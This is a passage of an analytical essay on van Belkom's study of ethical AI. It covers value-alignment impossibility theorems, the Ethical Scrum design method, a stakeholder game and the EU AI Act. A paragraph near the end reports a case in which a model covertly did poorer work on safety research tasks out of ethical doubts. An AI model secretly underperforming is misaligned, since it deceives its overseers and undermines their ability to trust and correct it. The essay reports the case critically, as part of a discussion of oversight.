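Van Belkom himself raises the main objection to intuitive learning, citing Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups. In van Belkom's summary, algorithms optimize for a single mathematical goal, and when several goals compete there is sometimes no mathematical solution.

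What Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses is more specific. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks all outcomes from worst to best. Philosophers who study how to compare populations of different sizes have proved that no such ranking can satisfy certain principles that most people find obvious. The simplest of these proofs, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. With invented numbers for welfare, it runs as follows:

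1. Start with a million very happy people, each with a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a huge number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so this is not worse.
3. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this equal society is at least as good as the unequal one.
4. Raise everyone to 3. This is clearly better.

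So the fourth population is better than the first. But by the remaining principle, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is such a group, it is also at least as good as the fourth, which is a contradiction. Therefore every ranking violates at least one of the four principles.

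This does not affect a car that chooses between two routes, because its choice does not determine how many people will exist, and the sums in the table are consistent. Eckersley thinks the debate about self-driving cars and disastrous dilemmas has received too much attention. He worries more about weapons, risk scores in criminal justice and systems that allocate medical care. He only conjectures that similar contradictions arise between values such as freedom, knowledge and well-being, though for fairness he could already cite proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Van Belkom's summary therefore goes further than Eckersley's proof.

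Some of the criticism does apply to weights. Suppose a system adds total well-being to average well-being at a fixed exchange rate that seems sensible today. If the population becomes much larger, the total grows with it but the average does not, so the average hardly affects the outcome. Adaptive learning does not solve this either. If people train a system by choosing between pairs of outcomes, their choices contain the same contradictions, and a system that turns them into one ranking must still violate some of the principles.

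Eckersley recommends making the goal uncertain. One way is a partial ranking, in which the system can conclude that it cannot compare two outcomes. He proves that when ethical principles rank outcomes in a circle, at least two of the comparisons must then stay open. The other way is to use probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. In a circle of n steps, at least one step then has a chance of at least 1/n of violating a principle, so with four steps that chance is at least 25%.

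The system could then act only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person. In the route example, suppose the car assigns a 60% probability to the first set of weights being right and 40% to the second. Route A is then 20 percentage points more likely to be best. If the car needs a lead of 30 points to act, it asks the passenger.

Van Belkom still thinks that intuitive learning is probably the only approach that can handle ethical questions this complex. He does not explain why the objection fails, and he overlooks the alternative in the paper he cites. He wants a system that can reason with uncertainty, which is close to Eckersley's proposal, but fixed weights do not allow for uncertainty about the goal. A better answer would be that weights suit everyday choices, within firm limits, and that people should decide the cases in which reasonable weights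 give different results. That works only if there is time to consult them, which there is not when a car cannot brake. Eckersley also admits that none of the ways to act under moral uncertainty is ideal.

Kester's later work moves in this direction. He and Aliman called Eckersley's warning justified for functions that depend only on outcomes, but argued that the theorems do not apply to their own formula, which also takes account of the starting situation, the action and the people who judge it. Someone in a small, happy population may find a huge and barely happy one repugnant. But people in the huge population may find a change to the small one repugnant, because it could mean that most of them die out. The formula avoids the contradiction by giving up a single ranking of outcomes, but a system that uses it might approve every step in a series of changes that ends where it began.

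In 2022, Aliman and Kester accepted Eckersley's uncertain goals as a second way round the theorems, provided the system hands uncertain cases back to people. They were also more cautious about moral models, describing them as temporary approximations that people must be able to update. TNO, which now has a research programme on such models, still aims for a car that can calculate the right behaviour in every imaginable situation. That seems too ambitious, but TNO also wants people to be able to correct the system.

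### What developers do in 2026

Anthropic published its first set of written principles for its Claude models in 2023. Claude had trouble applying them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Van Belkom makes the same objection to static learning. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the principles with a new constitution, which explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic uses the new constitution in training, both to create examples and to rank the model's answers, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

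This gives the model much of the room for judgment that van Belkom wanted, but with reasons in ordinary language instead of numerical weights. Some firm rules remain, however, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. When aims conflict, safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, generally comes before ethics. Anthropic's blog post "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026) explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The company therefore leaves everyday moral judgment to the model, but not the decision whether people may correct it. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the general-access models and mentions specialised models that it does not fully fit.

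Microsoft wants to leave less to the system. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had already promised AI that stays subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026) described the company's draft code, which requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a code is easier to check than a model's judgment, but like the red light, it will sometimes make a model stop where a sensible person would carry on.

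OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Van Belkom does not consider this possibility. He asks whether a system can weigh values well, but people also need to know when it has acted on its own judgment. Otherwise they cannot correct it, so a model with moral objections to a task should refuse openly.

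## What did the study ask of designers and lawmakers, and how was it received?

Van Belkom gives design teams and lawmakers the job of deciding how much safety and privacy should each count when an AI system weighs one against the other. For the design teams, he adapted scrum, a way of building software in short repeated rounds, into what he called the Ethical Scrum.

### From values to design requirements

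Van Belkom starts from a difference between ethicists, whose answers often lead to new questions, and technicians, who want concrete answers, such as how to express privacy in a form that a system can optimise. To connect the two, he uses the "values hierarchy" that Ibo van de Poel published in 2013, a pyramid with abstract values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

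A team gets from a value to a design requirement in three steps. It first defines the value, which most ethical guidelines already do. It then works out what the value means in a particular context, which produces a norm. Finally, it turns the norm into a measurable requirement. For transparency in a self-driving car, the norm could be that investigators can find out why the car crashed. The requirement could be that the car stores its sensor readings and steering commands from the 30 seconds before a collision.

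Requirements like this can become technical standards, and inspectors can base quality marks on them. But van Belkom thinks the hierarchy lacks a step, because it doesn't show how much each requirement counts when two of them clash. He expects these weights to change faster than the values themselves. Bernard ter Haar, an adviser at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and a member of the think tank, gives an example of such a change in his guest contribution. Until the 1960s, women teachers had to give up their jobs when they married because people thought family values required it, which most people now see as oppression.

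### Why short rounds?

Van Belkom counts value-sensitive design as a "waterfall" method, in which the team fixes the design at the start and then builds it. He objects that developers build AI by trial and error. Closing a security hole, for example, can change what the system needs to be safe, and requirements from the first stage can get lost before the last. In agile development, whose dominant form is scrum, the team builds a small working part in a round called a sprint and then decides what to do next.

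Van Belkom worked out the method with four researchers at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht. *An Agile Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2020), their joint position paper by Leijnen, Aldewereld and colleagues, discusses the method's drawbacks more openly than Part III does. Ethical decisions usually affect the whole product, so a team should make them early, but agile teams postpone decisions for as long as they can. Their short rounds are therefore better suited to adjusting a design than to making the basic choices behind it. Hospitals that want patient data to stay in their own buildings, for instance, have to decide that before anyone designs the system.

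They propose that the team go back to the EU guidelines when it writes its broad goals, when it splits these into smaller tasks and when it decides which tasks come first. Their example is a partly self-driving truck that develops a fault. The default is to stop at once, because a stationary truck is usually safer for its driver. But an insurer may want it to stop where the financial loss is smallest, and stopping at once may endanger other drivers. The team would notice these conflicts once it started on the details, and could then reconsider the default.

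### One collision, four interests

Scrum teams describe their tasks in user stories, one-sentence requirements written from a particular person's point of view. Van Belkom's version is "As [stakeholder] I want [value] in order to [interest] given [context]." He applies it to a collision between two self-driving cars.

| Stakeholder | What they want from transparency | What they want from privacy |
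|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Traceability, to find the system error and avoid collisions | Sound data, to avoid errors |
| User | Communication, to know what the car is doing and what happens next | Protection of personal information |
| Legislator | Explainability, to set stricter requirements | Control over access to data, to draw up protocols |
| Insurer | Explainability, to determine who is at fault | Control over access to data, to know who can see them and when |

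Traceability here covers the data and processes behind a decision, explainability means a suitable explanation of how the system reached it, and communication covers the system's accuracy and limits. The legislator and the insurer want the same thing for different reasons. The manufacturer wants to trace the error, which may conflict with the user's wish to protect personal data. Van Belkom concludes that most trade-offs are between groups of people rather than between people and the system.

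This improves on a guideline that only calls for transparency, and work in the financial sector supports it. According to Hogeschool Utrecht's *Continueringsnota 2022-2025*, the plan of the university's AI research group, the group developed a framework that matches kinds of explanation to groups of stakeholders. The group applied the framework in a project with the Dutch central bank, the financial markets regulator, the banking association and three large banks. Financial institutions had adopted explainability as a principle but were still working out how to apply it throughout the life of an AI system. Van Belkom had criticized guidelines in general for the same gap between principle and practice.

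User stories can express norms such as "Explainability, to determine who is at fault", but the team still has to decide what the car should record. The method also depends on whose stories are included. Van Belkom's example has none for a cyclist hit by one of the cars. Leijnen and colleagues suggest that teams can also write stories on behalf of society or future generations, but they admit that ethical concerns usually have no stakeholder of their own in a project.

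### From S to XL

Once the team has its stories, it has to weigh them. Scrum teams often use planning poker, in which members set priorities by giving tasks numbers such as 0, 1, 40 or 100. The joint paper proposes awarding points for ethical impact in the same way. In Part III, van Belkom prefers T-shirt sizes (S, M, L and XL) because numbers create the illusion that one interest is 100 times as important as another. He also doesn't want a good deed to make up for a bad one.

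The sizes are easier to discuss than numbers, but a goal function requires numbers. Van Belkom does not explain how to convert the sizes, and the method chosen can decide the outcome. Suppose design A protects the user's data, which the group rated XL. Design B lets the manufacturer trace the error, rated L, and gives the insurer an explanation, rated M. The table shows two ways of converting the sizes.

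| | S, M, L, XL = 1, 2, 3, 4 | S, M, L, XL = 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Design A (XL) | 4 | 8 |
| Design B (L + M) | 5 | 6 |
| Better design | B | A |

Both conversions keep the sizes in order, and neither makes one interest 100 times as important as another. But the group's ratings alone don't show which design is better. Adding up the numbers also allows the exchange that van Belkom wanted to avoid, since in the first column five S interests outweigh one XL.

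A team could try several conversions and go back to the group only if the conversions lead to different designs. It could also treat the XL interests as minimum requirements instead of adding anything up. That works for choosing the features of a product, but a car choosing a route still has to compare several goals.

### The design game

Van Belkom wanted a book about putting ethics into practice to come with something people could use, so STT made a game, *Ethics Inc*, with the standards institute NEN and the AI research group in Utrecht. Players act as a think tank advising a start-up, also called Ethics Inc, on an AI application that meets the EU guidelines. The game is for policymakers, developers, philosophers and anyone else interested.

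The players choose a chair and one of five cases. In one, two self-driving cars collide. In another, a judge adopts a robot judge's verdict unchanged, and the convicted person later turns out to be innocent. In the other three, a smart doorbell recognises people who merely walk past, a DNA test wrongly predicts diseases, and political parties learn to write their manifestos so that a voting aid recommends them. Players can also bring their own case.

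The group picks the four most important stakeholders from cards that include the programmer, the regulator and society. It then has 30 minutes to write three user stories for each, using interests taken from the EU guidelines. Players each put a card from S to XL face down on a story, then all reveal their cards at once so nobody can follow the others. Those with the highest and lowest cards explain their choice. If the group still disagrees, it votes again or rewrites the story. There are no individual winners.

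Next, the players set aside the interests they rated S or M and compare the L and XL ones. From these they put together the minimum that a trustworthy application needs, and then see which of the smaller interests still fit. This gives the larger interests priority without turning sizes into numbers, so the game partly avoids the problem with the goal function.

The secret vote and the duty to explain extreme scores are good choices because they reveal disagreements that a polite discussion might hide. But the players only represent the stakeholders, so four civil servants can agree on what an insurer or a wrongly convicted person wants and still be wrong. STT asked groups to report their experiences on a website for further research. Hogeschool Utrecht later listed the game among the AI innovations in its teaching for 2022 to 2025, but that document was a plan and contains no data on how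 many students played the game or whether they designed anything differently afterwards.

### What lawmakers should do

In Part III, van Belkom wants lawmakers to define the goal functions after listening to society. Programmers should be responsible only for making the system as intelligent as possible and optimising the goals they receive. Without clear legislation, he argues, developers and users don't know what others will judge them on.

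He illustrates this with the "appathon" that the Dutch Ministry of Health organised in April 2020 to find an app against the coronavirus. Developers had to make last-minute improvements under great pressure, and according to the experts involved, none of the apps met the relevant privacy guidelines. Van Belkom thinks the real fault lay in the way society deals with ethics, which leaves final responsibility with programmers. Someone has to decide, for example, whether it is worse to miss an infection or to quarantine a healthy person. It is also unclear whether an app should account for the higher risk people run in some areas or treat everyone the same.

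A lawmaker could decide how many healthy people the app may send into quarantine for each extra infection it finds. In an invented example, 1,000 people have been near an infected person and 50 of them caught the virus. On a sensitive setting, the app warns 400 people, including 45 of the infected. On a strict setting, it warns 120, including 30 of the infected. The sensitive setting finds 15 more infections but sends 265 more healthy people into quarantine, or about 18 for each extra infection. A programmer can calculate this ratio, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a political matter.

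The contest is weaker evidence than van Belkom suggests. The experts could tell that none of the apps met the privacy guidelines, so those guidelines were clear enough to apply. Haste explains the apps' failure at least as well as vague guidelines do. His argument about vagueness works better for the trade-off between missed infections and needless quarantine.

His division of labour also conflicts with his own method. He writes that a design becomes stronger as its context becomes more specific, but a parliament can't set weights for every product and situation. In the user stories, the legislator is one of four interested parties, while in his final advice it decides for all of them. Programmers also know things that lawmakers don't. Leijnen and colleagues point out that a developer may know of a new technique that resolves a conflict between two values, and STT itself describes the programmer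 in the game as someone who can spot problems and solutions that others miss. It would make more sense for lawmakers to set limits and settle the main trade-offs, and for programmers to help weigh the rest.

In van Belkom's volume, Ter Haar doubts that lawmakers are ready for this. He writes that ministries and parliament seem reluctant to act. They lack knowledge and are unsure whether the responsibility is national, European or global, and many people still believe in total freedom on the internet. He wants much more transparency about what happens in the digital world, so that society can decide from day to day what is acceptable. He does not believe anyone can regulate everything in advance.

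Marijn Janssen, professor of ICT and governance in Delft, puts more trust in checks beforehand. He thinks complete transparency is an illusion for most people, who don't even read the terms of an app, and he points out that nobody can see what happens in a human brain during a decision either. He therefore wants developers to test AI and know its possible side effects before people may use it, as with medicines. The comparison is useful, but developers keep updating an AI system after its release, so it also needs the continuing attention that ter Haar describes.

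### How far does the EU AI Act go?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, settles ter Haar's question about the level of government and partly follows Janssen's advice. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and requires providers of high-risk systems to show that their systems meet its requirements before selling them. But for most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself, whereas an independent agency approves medicines.

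The Act does not define goal functions. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves providers to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It does not specify which kind of error matters most in a system built to help judges, which counts as high-risk. The Act gives developers the clearer legal basis that van Belkom wanted, but leaves much of the weighing to them.

Technical standards should fill in part of this. Companies that follow the official European standards may assume that they meet the matching requirements of the Act, which is similar to van Belkom's method of turning values into measurable requirements. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. Even a good standard mostly describes how to test and document a system. If it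 also set the balance between, say, missed infections and needless quarantine, a committee of experts would be making the choice that van Belkom wanted to leave to elected lawmakers.

Van Belkom's main example, the self-driving car, largely falls outside the EU's final AI Act, which leaves cars mostly to separate EU rules for approving vehicles. Hogeschool Utrecht had listed the self-driving car as a high-risk system when it described the draft law.

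### Reception and later work

Much of the early coverage was van Belkom explaining his own work. Computable covered Part I in 2019, and Innovation Origins later published an interview with him in cooperation with the Dutch AI Coalition. An undated profile by Future Based presents the book and the game as tools for developers, policymakers and philosophers, but does not assess whether they work.

The more favourable judgments come from people close to the study. Patrick van der Duin, who was STT's director, calls it one of the first to connect thinking about the future directly with acting on it, in his epilogue to van Belkom's volume. Hogeschool Utrecht cites the joint paper for the idea that conflicts between values can lead to creative solutions that resolve them. It also wants to ensure that the results of AI don't depend on the choices of individual programmers. The ideas thus remained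 in use in Utrecht, but Stefan Leijnen, who leads the research group there, is the paper's first author and helped design the game.

None of this tests the method. Leijnen and colleagues wrote that it needed empirical research in their paper, which they presented at a workshop on human-centred AI in September 2020. In a simple test, several teams would get the same assignment, half of them would use the Ethical Scrum, and outsiders would compare the designs without knowing which team made which.

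Van Belkom later became director of STT. According to Future Based, after the AI study he turned to the impact of technology on the future of democracy. That subject follows naturally from Part III, where he asks lawmakers to listen to society before they set the goals for AI but hardly discusses how.
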